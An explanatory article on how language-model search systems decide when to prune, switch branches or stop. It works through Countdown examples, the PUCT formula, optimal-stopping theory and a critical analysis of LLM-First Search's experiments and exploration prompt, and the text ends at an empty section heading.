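# Asking a language model whether to keep exploring or stop: self-judged search control and how it fails

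## Search by a language model and the decisions it can be given

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the simplest case, it writes a solution from start to finish, and any early mistake stays in. With search, the model proposes several possible next steps, an ordinary program records where each one leads, and the program can switch to another path when one fails. Researchers have applied search to arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, programming, web browsing and gathering documents.

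Such a search needs a controller to decide which lines to drop, when to switch from the current line to another, and when to stop. Traditionally, the controller is a fixed rule. Some recent systems use the language model as the controller, so it has to judge its own progress.

### A small tree

*LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) used the number game Countdown to compare ways of controlling a search. The player gets a handful of numbers and a target, and combines two numbers at a time by addition, subtraction, multiplication or whole-number division. Each result replaces the two numbers used. The player wins when the only number left equals the target. With 39, 66, 33 and 13 and a target of 50, one solution is 39 + 13 = 52, then 66 ÷ 33 = 2, then 52 − 2 = 50.

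A state is the situation after some number of steps. The opening state here holds four numbers, and the step 39 + 13 leads to a state holding 66, 33 and 52. A branch is a line of steps leading away from a state, and the frontier is the set of branches the search has found but not yet followed. With n numbers left, there are up to 2n(n − 1) possible operations. Starting with four numbers therefore allows up to 24 operations at the first step, 12 at the second and 4 at the third, for at most 1,152 complete sequences. Starting with seven numbers allows up to about 232 million sequences.

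Of the 24 opening steps, only 39 + 13 and 66 ÷ 33 can still lead to 50. Subtracting 39 from 66, for instance, leaves 27, 33 and 13, which can make 47 but never 50. A search therefore needs a value estimate, a score for how likely a state or step is to lead to a solution. In the systems discussed here, the language model provides the score. The program shows it the state and prompts it for a number between 0 and 1. A perfect judge would give 1 to two of the opening steps and 0 to the other 22. The search also has a budget, a limit on steps, tool calls or tokens.

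The program around the model writes the prompts, runs the actions and keeps track of the state. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this program the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. In Countdown, the harness can also do the arithmetic and list the legal operations.

The same structure also appears outside puzzles. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) describes document search as a repeated choice between reading the next item in an existing ranked list and issuing a new query, which creates a new list. Continuing with a list that has been useful is exploitation, while opening a new one to see what it contains is exploration. Each document read uses one unit of a fixed budget, so exploring leaves less of the budget for exploitation.

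### Pruning, switching and stopping

It is easy to speak of all three of the controller's decisions as "giving up", but they cost different things when they go wrong.

Pruning permanently removes a branch from the search. If the controller prunes both 39 + 13 and 66 ÷ 33 at the start, the search cannot solve the puzzle, however large its budget. If it prunes only one, the search can still reach the solution by doing the other operation first. The harm from a pruning error therefore depends on how many other routes to the goal remain, and the controller usually lacks this information.

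The switch decision is the choice between continuing the current path and moving to another branch, and it leaves the frontier intact. A search that has played 66 − 39 and keeps getting 47 can waste up to 48 sequences there before exhausting the possibilities. A search that leaves the state with 66, 33 and 52 one step too early loses less, because that state stays on the frontier and the search can return to it. Under a tight budget, though, the search may run out of tokens before it returns to a postponed branch, which has the same effect as pruning it.

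The stopping decision is the choice between searching further and ending with an answer. A model can stop too early, giving a wrong or incomplete answer while a better one was still on the frontier, or too late, after taking steps that add nothing. Late stopping is rare in Countdown because anyone can verify the final sum. A search for evidence has no such check, and the next document might always be the one that matters.

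### How fixed rules make these decisions

The simplest rule keeps the best k states at each level and drops the rest. Herr and colleagues tested a version with k = 5, adapted from the 2023 method Tree of Thoughts. The model scores every state at the current depth, and the program expands the five with the highest scores. The run ends when the top-scored state is a finished one or the tokens run out. Pruning is the only control over the search, because the five states advance together, with no decision about switching between them, and the program never returns to a dropped state. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, this rule solved 82% of Countdown games with three numbers, 9% with five and none with seven. Herr and colleagues attribute the weakness to the lack of backtracking, which is plausible, since both rules that can backtrack solved every three-number game.

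Best-first search prunes nothing. The program keeps all unexpanded states in a queue and always expands the one with the highest score, so it switches paths whenever a state elsewhere outscores everything on the current path. It stops when it finds a solution or exhausts its budget. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) describes a version for web browsing that also stops once a state's value passes a set threshold. The rule's weakness is that it makes no allowance for errors in the scores. If the states in a region with no solution all score 0.8, the search will expand every one of them before it tries the correct branch, which scores 0.7. With this rule, GPT-4o solved 49% of the five-number games and 11% of the seven-number ones.

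Monte Carlo tree search adds a memory of where the search has already been. The program makes many passes through the tree, each from the opening state downwards, until it reaches a state it has not yet examined. There it asks the model for a value estimate and for a probability over the available steps, and it carries the value back up the path to update the averages. (The older form of the method played random continuations to the end instead of asking for an estimate.) On the way down, the program chooses at each state s the step a with the highest value of

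Q(s, a) + c · P(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

This is the PUCT formula, short for predictor upper confidence tree. Q(s, a), the exploitation term, is the average value that earlier passes found beneath the step. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus. P(a | s) is the prior, the probability that the model gave the step before it was tried. N(s) counts the visits to the state and N(s, a) counts how many of them took this step, so the bonus shrinks when the step is taken and grows slowly when other steps are taken instead. The exploration constant c sets the weight of the bonus relative to the average.

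Suppose a search has visited a state 16 times. The first visit discovered the state, 12 went on to step A, and 3 went on to step B. A has an average value of 0.7 and a prior of 0.5, while B has an average value of 0.4 and a prior of 0.3. With c = 1, the totals are about 0.85 for A and 0.70 for B, so the search continues with A. With c = 2.5 and the same evidence about both steps, the totals are about 1.08 for A and 1.15 for B, so the search turns to B.

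Herr and colleagues ran the method with three values of the constant. These are the percentages of games that GPT-4o solved:

| Exploration constant | Countdown, 5 numbers | Countdown, 7 numbers | Sudoku, 4×4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.00 | 32.63 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 62.22 | 33.33 | 2.22 |
| 2.5 | 60.00 | 24.44 | 0.00 |

The choice between a constant of 0.5 and 1.0 hardly matters in Countdown, but in Sudoku 0.5 solves everything and 1.0 solves almost nothing. This is probably because Sudoku needs a deeper search. Seven-number Countdown takes six steps, whereas a Sudoku takes one correct entry for every empty cell, and a search that keeps sampling alternatives near the top may use up its tokens before it reaches the bottom. A fixed rule can work well, since the well-tuned one was perfect on the small Sudoku, but somebody has to find the right constant beforehand for each kind of task and perhaps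 for each model. With the stronger o3-mini, the setting that had scored 100% fell to about 91%. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives typical constants between 1 and 4 for mathematics and advises higher ones for agents that act over long horizons, so neither range would have led a user to the 0.5 that worked here.

### When another step is worth its cost

None of these rules takes into account what a further step is worth. An economic rule would take another step only while the expected improvement exceeds the cost. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to a harness that must decide how many tools from a ranked list to give an agent. They subtract the expected value of stopping now from that of adding one tool and then stopping, and divide the difference by the tool's cost. The tool is worth adding if the result is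 at least λ, which converts one unit of cost into units of task value.

Suppose success is worth 1 and each step subtracts 0.05. If the next step has a 0.10 chance of success, its expected net gain is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, and the search should take it. If that step fails and the following one has only a 0.03 chance of success, the expected net gain is −0.02 and the search should stop. A controller that took that second step anyway would lower the expected value of the whole plan from 0.05 to 0.032.

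If the same two chances come in the opposite order, the first step has a 0.03 chance of success and a penalty of 0.05, so a controller that looks only one step ahead refuses to begin. Yet that step leads to one with a 0.10 chance, and the two together are worth −0.02 + 0.97 × 0.05, or nearly 0.03. The problem is worse in Countdown. With four numbers, neither of the first two operations can win, so the one-step rule would decline to start even on a puzzle it could solve for a total penalty of 0.15. In principle, the controller should compare stopping with the best of all longer continuations. Feng and colleagues derive that condition for tools whose values add up. They show that the search should continue if some run of the next tools has a positive total surplus, regardless of the nearest tool's own surplus.

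*Selecting Computations* (2012) explains that the one-step rule tends to stop too early because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. The paper also proves that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the optimal policy computes too, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. Another theorem shows that the optimal policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If success is worth 1 and each step costs 0.05, the average is at most 20 steps.

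One of the rule's two sources is the theory of optimal stopping, which includes the "Pandora's box" problem that the economist Martin Weitzman set out in 1979. A decision-maker faces closed boxes, each with a known opening cost and a known distribution of possible rewards, and may stop at any time and keep the best reward found. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats repeated answers from a language model as identical boxes, for which Weitzman's solution is to keep sampling until a reward passes a threshold. The threshold is the reward at which the expected improvement from one more sample equals the cost of that sample. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a cost of 0.05, it is about 0.68. *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (2026) uses the same theory to choose which of several models to query next and when to stop. Looking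 one box ahead is good enough for these problems because the boxes are independent, but the steps of a search tree build on one another, so a step that looks poor can lead to a good result later.

The other ancestor is metareasoning, reasoning about which reasoning to do, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed in work including *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines their central quantity, the value of computation, as the expected improvement in a decision from performing a computation and continuing optimally afterwards, minus a penalty for the computations involved. Deliberation ends when no computation has a positive value. Assuming optimal continuation avoids the difficulty with looking one step ahead, but calculating the value then takes so much computation that practical systems use approximations.

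In both traditions, the decision to stop depends on the expected gain from continuing, which a value estimate does not contain. Suppose two searches are each 60% likely to have gathered enough evidence already, but the next document has a 0.10 chance of supplying what is missing in the first and a 0.03 chance in the second. If another document is worth reading only when that chance exceeds 0.05, the first search should continue and the second should stop. A judge who reported 60% for both would be accurate, but that estimate alone would not show which search to stop.

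### When the model judges its own search

Even under the fixed rules, the language model scores the states, and in Monte Carlo tree search it also supplies the prior. It doesn't apply the rule or, in Countdown, verify the answer, but designers can give it those tasks one at a time. Li reports that in Think-on-Graph, a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph, the program asks the model after each round whether it has enough information to answer. LLM-First Search gives the model the switch decision. Control is self-judged when the model that proposes the steps also makes these choices from its own assessment, without an outside check.

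There are decent reasons to ask a language model whether to keep exploring or stop. The model can read the problem and recognize that it is a Sudoku, for example, which an exploration constant cannot do. Wei and colleagues note that using the same model as judge also saves developers from training and maintaining a separate evaluator.

The drawback is that the proposals and the judgements now share the same errors. A model that proposes 66 − 39 because it looks like progress towards 50 may score the resulting state highly for the same reason, and asking it again does not provide an independent check. The model also has to guess the quantities in the stopping rule. If the real chance of improvement is 0.03 and the model estimates 0.10, it takes a step that loses 0.02 on average. With those two probabilities swapped, it stops and forgoes an average gain of 0.05.

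Self-judged control also lacks a safeguard found in the PUCT formula. In PUCT, the bonus for a neglected step grows with the number of visits to its state, so with enough passes the search will try even a step that the model scored low, provided its prior was not zero. When a model simply answers "continue" or "switch", there is no such bonus, and the model can keep choosing the same branch until the budget runs out.

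How much search helps depends heavily on whether an external check, such as a unit test or a verified sum, is applied to the final answer. Wei and colleagues report that Monte Carlo tree search routinely brings gains of 10–40% over single-pass answers in mathematics and program synthesis, where such checks exist. When the scores guiding the search track correctness only weakly, they find that search relies too much on misleading signals and that more of it can lower accuracy.

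## How LLM-First Search lets the model choose when to switch branches

*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which the program keeps full control of the search and the model has no memory between calls. LLM-First Search, which Herr and colleagues released in June 2025, lets the model decide when to switch branches. As the search moves along a path, the program asks the model whether to "explore", meaning to leave the current path for another branch, and acts on the answer.

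### The loop, line by line

A run begins at the opening state with an empty queue and repeats five operations:

1. The program lists the legal steps from the current state, and the model gives each of them a value between 0 and 1 in a single call.
2. The program takes the step with the highest value and works out the state it leads to.
3. It puts the other steps, with their values, into a priority queue. This is a waiting list that always releases its highest-valued entry first, however long ago that entry went in.
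4. It shows the model the new state, the path that led there and the steps now open, and asks whether to explore. The model reasons in text and finishes with "true" or "false".
5. If the answer is "false", the program goes back to the first operation and continues from the new state. If the answer is "true", it pops the queue, which means that it removes the top entry, restores the state that entry came from, makes the step and carries on from there.

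The loop ends when the puzzle is solved or the run reaches its token limit, so the model doesn't decide when to stop. It also doesn't prune any steps, since the ones it ranks lower stay in the queue.

The model therefore controls only when the search leaves a path. Where the search goes next depends on the order of the queue, and that order depends on values the model gave earlier, sometimes many calls earlier. The explore question doesn't include the contents of the queue, so the model must judge whether leaving is worthwhile without knowing which entry the program would take next.

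Best-first search uses a similar queue but leaves a path as soon as the queue holds an option with a higher score. LLM-First Search stays on the path, regardless of what is in the queue, until the model answers "true". This makes it much more persistent, which matters for interpreting its results.

### A wrong turn in Countdown

In the puzzle with 39, 66, 33 and 13 and a target of 50, four of the 24 possible opening operations are divisions that leave a fraction, so 20 are legal. Suppose the model gives 39 + 13 = 52 the highest value. The program takes that step and queues the other 19, and the model chooses to continue from the state with 66, 33 and 52.

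Ten steps are legal from there. The best is 66 ÷ 33 = 2, because 52 − 2 then gives the target, 50. But suppose the model gives 66 − 33 = 33 a value of 0.8 and the division only 0.7. The program takes the subtraction and queues the other nine steps. That leaves 52 and 33, which can legally produce only 85, 19 or 1,716. This branch cannot reach 50, so the model should answer "true" to the explore question.

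If nothing else in the queue has a value of 0.7 or more, the program pops 66 ÷ 33, restores the state with 66, 33 and 52, and does the division, leaving 52 and 2. The model continues, ranks 52 − 2 first, and solves the puzzle. The misranking only added a few calls, because the queue kept the correct step.

If the model had instead given 66 − 39 a value of 0.75 in the opening call, that entry would outrank 66 ÷ 33. When the model correctly answered "true" at the dead end, the program would pop 66 − 39 and reach a state with 27, 33 and 13, from which 50 can't be made. The search would have moved to a different part of the tree, even though the step it needed, 66 ÷ 33, was one state back.

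The detour can also get longer. If the model continues from 27, 33 and 13, it scores nine more legal steps. Three of them produce 60, 40 and 46, all within ten of the target, and any that scores above 0.7 will come out of the queue before 66 ÷ 33. With four numbers, the search would probably still get back to the division before reaching the token limit, but with seven it may not, because the opening call alone can put 83 entries in the queue.

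The decision to switch was correct in both versions. Judging it by whether the search then found the solution quickly would make it a success in the first version and a failure in the second, even though the only difference was a score from an earlier call.

The search can even return to the same dead end, because the queue still holds the opening step 66 − 33. If the search pops this step and then adds 39 and 13, it will again have 52 and 33. Sharon notes that different sequences of steps can produce the same state, which may make it possible to use duplicate detection, a standard technique in classical search. Detecting duplicates would be easy in Countdown, since the program only has to compare the remaining numbers.

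### Values from separate calls in one queue

The detour happened because the program compared a 0.75 from one call with a 0.7 from another. Within a single call, the model scores the steps together and only the order of the scores matters, so a model that rates everything 0.2 too high will still pick the same step. The queue mixes scores from different calls, and the loop never puts them on a common scale, so their level matters as well. If the model scores steps of similar quality much higher in the opening call than in later ones, weak opening steps will rank ahead of good later ones.

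Values are also hard to compare across depths. The value of an opening step is a guess about everything that might follow, while the last step of a Countdown puzzle can be checked with arithmetic. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) examines best-first search over one shared frontier, using scores from a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps. One version adjusts the scores to favour deeper states. A similar adjustment could have put 66 ÷ 33, available after one step, ahead of 66 − 39 at the opening, but it would also make the search slower to abandon a bad first step.

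### The experiments

Herr and colleagues tested the method with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini on its low-effort setting. The tasks were Countdown with three, five and seven numbers and Sudoku on 4×4 and 6×6 grids, and the baselines were the three fixed rules described earlier. Their code repository, *LLM-First Search (LFS)*, lists the settings for reproducing the results, which include 20 puzzles per task with five runs on each. Each run is limited to 1,000,000 tokens for Countdown, 100,000 for 4×4 Sudoku and 500,000 for 6×6 Sudoku.

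One seven-number puzzle in the repository has the numbers 60, 96, 84, 22, 5, 26 and 30 and a target of 75. Its listed solution starts with 60 + 96 = 156, more than twice the target, and later divides 156 by 26 to get a useful 6. A judge that ranked steps by how close their results were to 75 would rank this first step low.

These are the win rates in per cent, with the exploration constant of tree search at 0.5:

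| Task | Model | Best-first search | Monte Carlo tree search | LLM-First Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3 numbers | GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Countdown, 5 numbers | GPT-4o | 49.47 | 60.00 | 63.16 |
| Countdown, 5 numbers | o3-mini | 52.63 | 69.47 | 70.53 |
| Countdown, 7 numbers | GPT-4o | 11.11 | 32.63 | 47.37 |
| Countdown, 7 numbers | o3-mini | 13.33 | 41.05 | 78.95 |
| Sudoku, 4×4 | GPT-4o | 41.05 | 100 | 96.84 |
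| Sudoku, 4×4 | o3-mini | 61.05 | 90.53 | 96.84 |
| Sudoku, 6×6 | GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 2.22 |
| Sudoku, 6×6 | o3-mini | 0 | 4.21 | 25.26 |

LLM-First Search outperforms tree search almost only on the harder puzzles. With seven numbers, it solved 47% against tree search's 33% using GPT-4o, and 79% against 41% using o3-mini. On the larger Sudoku with o3-mini, it solved 25% against 4%. With five numbers, the two methods performed about equally. On the small Sudoku with GPT-4o, tree search did better and used fewer tokens.

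The samples are small. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/95, which fits 19 puzzles with five runs each, and the rest fit nine puzzles. If so, the one-point lead on five-number Countdown with o3-mini amounts to a single run. Herr and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's output, to zero, so repeated runs on the same puzzle add less information than runs on new puzzles would.

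For five-number Countdown with o3-mini, the reported 95% confidence intervals are 48.6–92.5% for LLM-First Search and 47.3–91.7% for tree search. Calculated the same way, the seven-number intervals with GPT-4o would be about 23–71% for LLM-First Search and 10–55% for tree search, which overlap heavily. With o3-mini they would be about 59–99% and 17–65%, which barely overlap. A puzzle-by-puzzle comparison would be more precise, but on these intervals the seven-number result with o3-mini is the only large gap that is clearly distinguishable from noise.

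Herr and colleagues chose the constant of 0.5 from runs with GPT-4o and kept it for o3-mini. This is a fair test of their practical point that their method needs no such tuning, but it leaves open how large the gap would have been if tree search had used a constant chosen for o3-mini.

They also conclude that LLM-First Search benefits more than tree search from a stronger model. Averaged over five-number and seven-number Countdown, its win rate rose by a relative 39% when o3-mini replaced GPT-4o, compared with 21% for tree search. Nearly all of its increase came from the seven-number puzzles. With five numbers, tree search improved more, by 16% compared with 12%. Results from two models and one favourable task are weak evidence for a general trend.

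### Whether the switch decision explains the gain

The appendix reports token use and tree sizes, compares exploration constants for tree search, and shows example trees. It doesn't report how often the model chose to explore, and it has no ablation that removes or replaces the explore question while keeping everything else the same. The experiments therefore compare whole systems, which differ in more than what decides when to switch.

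Best-first search makes far more model calls for scoring than LLM-First Search, which makes it an imperfect control even though it has a queue and no explore question. In the published pseudocode, it makes a separate call for every state that a step leads to. Following a single path to the bottom of a seven-number puzzle can take 224 such calls: 84 at the opening, then 60, 40, 24, 12 and 4. LLM-First Search needs six scoring calls for the same path and about as many explore questions. Each scoring call is longer because it covers dozens of steps, but the program sends the rules and the path once per state instead of once per step.

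Under a fixed token limit, that difference alone could produce a large gap in win rates. Pendurkar and Sharon, in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, criticise search methods for overlooking how much compute model calls use when the budget is limited. Their method guides the search with the probabilities the model already assigns to its proposals, so it needs no extra calls for evaluation. Wei and colleagues argue that reported gains from search often mix up model size, the compute used for evaluation and the compute used to check answers. They recommend reporting these separately and plotting performance against total compute. They also warn that when evaluation takes up most of the budget, little is left for searching deeper, which seems to be what happened to best-first search in these experiments.

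The comparison with Monte Carlo tree search is fairer on token use, because that method makes only two calls for each new state, but the token limit still matters. With GPT-4o on seven-number puzzles, tree search used an average of about 810,000 to 910,000 of the 1,000,000 tokens allowed per puzzle, depending on the exploration constant. A run ends early only when it finds a solution, so every failed run used up its tokens, and some might have succeeded with more.

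A simpler explanation for the gain over tree search is persistence. Monte Carlo tree search spreads its visits over many alternatives, whereas LLM-First Search follows one path down until the model decides to leave it. The trees in the appendix fit this description. LLM-First Search's trees are never larger than those of tree search, and in the seven-number example its tree is much narrower. Herr and colleagues see this as a sign of well-guided exploration, but any rule that followed one path to the bottom before trying another would also produce narrow trees.

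In Countdown, following a path to its end takes little compute, because a seven-number path has only six steps. A good control would therefore ignore the model's answer and continue until no legal step remained, and only then pop the queue. If this control also solved around 79% of the seven-number puzzles with o3-mini, the explore question would be adding nothing, whereas a drop to around 41% would suggest that the question accounted for most of the method's advantage. A second control could switch at random as often as the model does, to separate the effect of when switches happen from the effect of how many there are.

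Herr and colleagues also did not test how many puzzles o3-mini would solve by attempting each one repeatedly until an answer passed a check or a million tokens ran out. This is an obvious baseline because a reasoning model can try several approaches within a single response, and a program can check the final sum with almost no computation. Without that result, it is hard to tell whether the harder puzzles needed an external tree.

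The experiments support the more modest conclusion that a model can decide when to switch branches without ruining the search. On these puzzles, the resulting system performed about as well as tree search or better, and no one had to set an exploration constant.

### What the puzzles make easy

To pop the queue, the program must return to an earlier state, which Herr and colleagues list as a limitation of the method. In Countdown the state is a short list of numbers, so restoring it is trivial. For an agent that writes software, the state may include edited files, running processes and the contents of a database. *Guided Search Strategies In Non-serializable Environments With Applications To Software Engineering Agents* (2025) points out that methods such as Monte Carlo tree search are often unsuitable for agents that run code in containers, which are isolated environments, because intermediate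 states there are hard to save and restore.

The same objection applies to LLM-First Search. A program without saved states could repeat all the steps from the beginning, but this uses up budget and may not lead to the same place twice. It also cannot undo an email the agent has already sent. In such settings, leaving a path may use a lot of the budget or be irreversible, and the explore question would have to account for that.

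In both puzzles, the program can also list every legal step, so the correct step is always available and the model can only fail by ranking it too low. In open-ended tasks, the model has to come up with the steps itself. *LiTS* (Li and Tao, 2026), which presents a software framework for building tree searches, reports that when the number of possible actions is unlimited, the bottleneck is the variety of the model's proposals, not the quality of the scores. If the queue contains only near-copies of one failing approach, the search will move from one copy to the next even if the model answers the explore question perfectly.

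### Newer models and later systems

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o3-mini from early 2025, and both are far behind the models in use at the end of 2026. No one appears to have independently replicated the results. A newer model would probably score the steps better, which would help every method in the table. It might also solve seven-number Countdown in one response, and then the puzzle would no longer test search control.

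Newer models may not answer the explore question as older ones did. *DORA Explorer* (2026) puts a similar question to models playing text adventure games. Before each action, the model chooses between acting greedily and exploring, which here means listing several candidate actions rather than returning to an old branch. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, Llama-3.1 70B chose to explore at 70% of steps, Mistral 22B at 28% and Llama-3.1 8B at 11%. In ScienceWorld, a set of simple science tasks, the 70B model's rate dropped to 8%. The same question can therefore produce very different amounts of exploration depending on the model and the task, though these rates do not show which choices were right.

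More recent models also differ in how many branches they open. In the game in *Re-Search* (2026), a model starts from a paper's research problem and asks yes-or-no questions to work out the paper's approach. Across 200 papers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 opened between 5.2 and 5.5 main branches per game on average, while GPT-OSS-120B opened 13.7. The success of LLM-First Search with o3-mini may therefore depend partly on that model's tendency to stay on a branch or leave it, and another model of similar strength could do worse with the same loop.

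Several systems from the autumn of 2026 also let the model choose where to switch. All of them are for automated research, where an agent proposes ideas, runs experiments and builds on the results. In *AIM* (2026), the agent first states whether to explore or exploit across clusters of related ideas, then makes the same choice among the ideas within the selected cluster. In *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026), a model reads the whole record after each round and chooses to explore, exploit or stop, whereas LLM-First Search leaves the stopping decision to the program. The model also picks the version to build on, either the original baseline or the best result so far.

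*AgentDiscover* (2026) lets its agents write their own queries to a database of past work instead of following a fixed search algorithm. Their most frequent query lists how many times agents have tried each idea and the best score it reached. Agents can sort this list by attempts to find directions that have had little testing, or by score to find ones that have worked. The PUCT formula combines similar quantities, but here the agent decides how much weight each one gets.

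In all three systems, the model has information about the alternatives when it chooses, whereas in LLM-First Search it can't see the queue. Having this information should help in cases like the Countdown detour, where the model was right to leave but couldn't choose where the search went next. However, one bad judgement can then affect both when the search switches and where it goes.

None of this measures whether a particular switch was correct. To measure that, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, built controllable environments where they identify both kinds of error from an agent's actions, without access to its internal policy. Countdown would allow a more direct test, because any state with five numbers has at most 46,080 sequences of operations, few enough for a program to try them all. The program could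 mark every state where the model chose to continue although no solution remained, and every state the model left while a solution was still reachable. Continuing from a state with no solution is always an error, but leaving a solvable state is an error only if the search then does worse elsewhere, which depends on the queue.

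## What the model is told to weigh

In LLM-First Search, the model decides whether to explore based on a prompt that Herr and colleagues wrote by hand. The wording affects the decision by naming the signals to consider, supplying information about some of them, and setting how sure the model should be before it leaves a path.

### The exploration prompt

The Countdown version opens with the rules of the game and then lists twelve considerations in four groups. It then gives an instruction on when to explore and one worked example. At the end, the program inserts the current path and the operations now available.

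| Group | Signal | What the model has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the current path | Numbers close to the target | The list of numbers |
| | Useful numbers | The same list, plus judgement |
| | Clear ways to reach the target | Arithmetic when two or three numbers remain, a guess when there are more |
| Signs of trouble | Distant numbers with no clear way to combine them | The distance is visible, the rest is often a guess |
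| | Repeated or circular operations | The current path only |
| | No beneficial operations left | A list of legal operations, whose benefit the model must estimate |
| Value of alternatives | Operations already performed | A simple count |
| | Quality of unexplored paths | Almost nothing |
| | Diminishing returns | A guess, with no record of earlier scores or tokens used |
| Confidence | Clear evidence that the path cannot succeed | Arithmetic near the end, a guess before that |
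| | Obviously better unexplored paths | Almost nothing |
| | Risk of continuing compared with exploring | A guess |

The signals the model can read directly are not very informative. Closeness to the target is misleading in puzzles like the one with a target of 75 whose solution starts with 60 + 96 = 156. The number of operations so far gives no information beyond the list of remaining numbers, because every Countdown operation shortens that list by one. For the same reason, a path can never return to an earlier state. Different branches can reach the same state, as when the search reaches 52 and 33 by two routes, but the prompt covers only the current route.

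Two of the twelve signals explicitly concern unexplored paths, but the template doesn't include the queue. The model can infer a little about those paths from the current one. For example, when the remaining numbers are 52 and 33, it can infer from the earlier state of 66, 33 and 52 that 66 ÷ 33 would have been a better step, but it can't determine whether that step is at the top of the queue.

The Sudoku version has only four considerations:

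- whether the board has naked singles (cells that can take only one value) or hidden singles (values that fit only one cell in a row, column or box)
- whether it has contradictions or cells with no valid move
- how many values remain possible in the other cells
- whether the board shows progress or a deadlock

An ordinary program could work out most of these factors exactly from the board, without a model. An empty cell with no possible value proves that the current board has no solution. A board without such a cell may still have no solution, because a wrong entry may not produce a visible contradiction until several moves later. Progress is harder to judge because this template includes the current board but not earlier ones. The template doesn't mention the quality of other branches, so the model isn't asked for a comparison it has no means of making.

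### How sure the model has to be

Both versions permit exploring only if the model is "certain" that the current state cannot lead to a solution and that switching is "the best use of time". Taken literally, the second condition can hardly ever be met in Countdown, because it depends on a queue that the model can't see. The final request in the prompt uses a looser standard, leaving the model to decide which choice is "the most optimal". Switching away from a path that is 80% likely to be dead may meet this standard but not the requirement to be certain.

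The single worked example also favours staying. It shows the numbers 52 and 2 with a target of 50, lists 52 − 2 among the possible operations, and gives the answer "false". No example shows a path that the model should leave.

To see what the threshold implies, let p be the probability that the current path is a dead end, L the loss from leaving a live path, and S the loss from staying on a dead one. The expected loss is pS from staying and (1 − p)L from leaving, so the model should leave when p exceeds L / (L + S). The table applies this rule to a path that is 80% likely to be dead.

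| L, cost of leaving a live path | S, cost of staying on a dead path | Leave when p exceeds | Expected cost of staying | Expected cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 96% | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 7.2 | 0.2 |

A model that waits until it is 96% sure will stay in all four cases. Staying is correct in the first case, makes no difference in the second, loses 0.6 on average in the third, and loses 7.0 in the fourth.

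The figure of 96% is roughly what people mean by "certain". *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines results from several studies of human readers and gives "certain" an average probability of 0.96, "almost certain" 0.92 and "reasonably certain" 0.80. By the formula above, changing "certain" to "reasonably certain" would imply that a wrong departure is 4 times as bad as a wrong stay, rather than about 25 times. A model may not use the human scale, though. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models translated such words into numbers much as people do, but their prior beliefs about the statement distorted the result. The same word could therefore set a different threshold for a path that the model already rates highly.

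A high bar for leaving a path makes sense in Countdown for two reasons. Dead ends are short, since a path with three numbers left has at most two more steps. Leaving can also lose a state permanently. The queue keeps the steps that the model ranked lower, but in the published pseudocode the state that the model leaves does not go back into the queue. This is the only place where LLM-First Search prunes. If the model abandons the state with 52 and 2, that state is lost because the program has not yet queued 52 − 2. The search can still solve the puzzle by starting with 66 ÷ 33 and adding 39 and 13 afterwards, but not every state has a second route.

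The same instruction would be a poor choice for document search, where a fruitless line of queries has no natural end and an agent can usually repeat an old query. It also makes the results from LLM-First Search harder to interpret. If the method does well because it is persistent, some of that persistence may come from the word "certain" and from an example that ends in "false", rather than from the model's judgement. Herr and colleagues did not publish runs with a different wording, which would have been an easy way to check.

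### Whether models follow a stated threshold

All this assumes that the model estimates a probability and compares it with the bar, which experiments on abstention give reasons to doubt. In these experiments, a model chooses between answering a question and declining. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only when confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), or about 91% for a penalty of 10. On a set of very hard questions, the models kept answering nearly every question as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100.

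With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, but only 26% of its decisions agreed with the threshold implied by its own confidence. Adding an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding changed almost nothing.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) separates three requirements for following a threshold: the model must have an abstention reply available, have a usable estimate of the probability, and apply the threshold to that estimate. Naming the abstention reply in the prompt meets only the first requirement, yet it can raise abstention by itself. When the prompt didn't name that reply, raising the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points. On as many as 40% of the questions, one version of a model made decisions that no consistent use of the thresholds could produce, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at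 a high one.

The switch rate alone therefore cannot show whether a model is applying the standard of certainty in the explore question. A test would have to vary the wording on the same states and check whether the model leaves more paths as the required certainty falls, starting with those it considers least promising.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), however, changing a model's internal activations altered how often it abstained, partly by shifting its confidence. Models can therefore have an internal signal that influences such choices, even if a threshold written in the prompt has little effect.

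### TreeSeeker's three ratings

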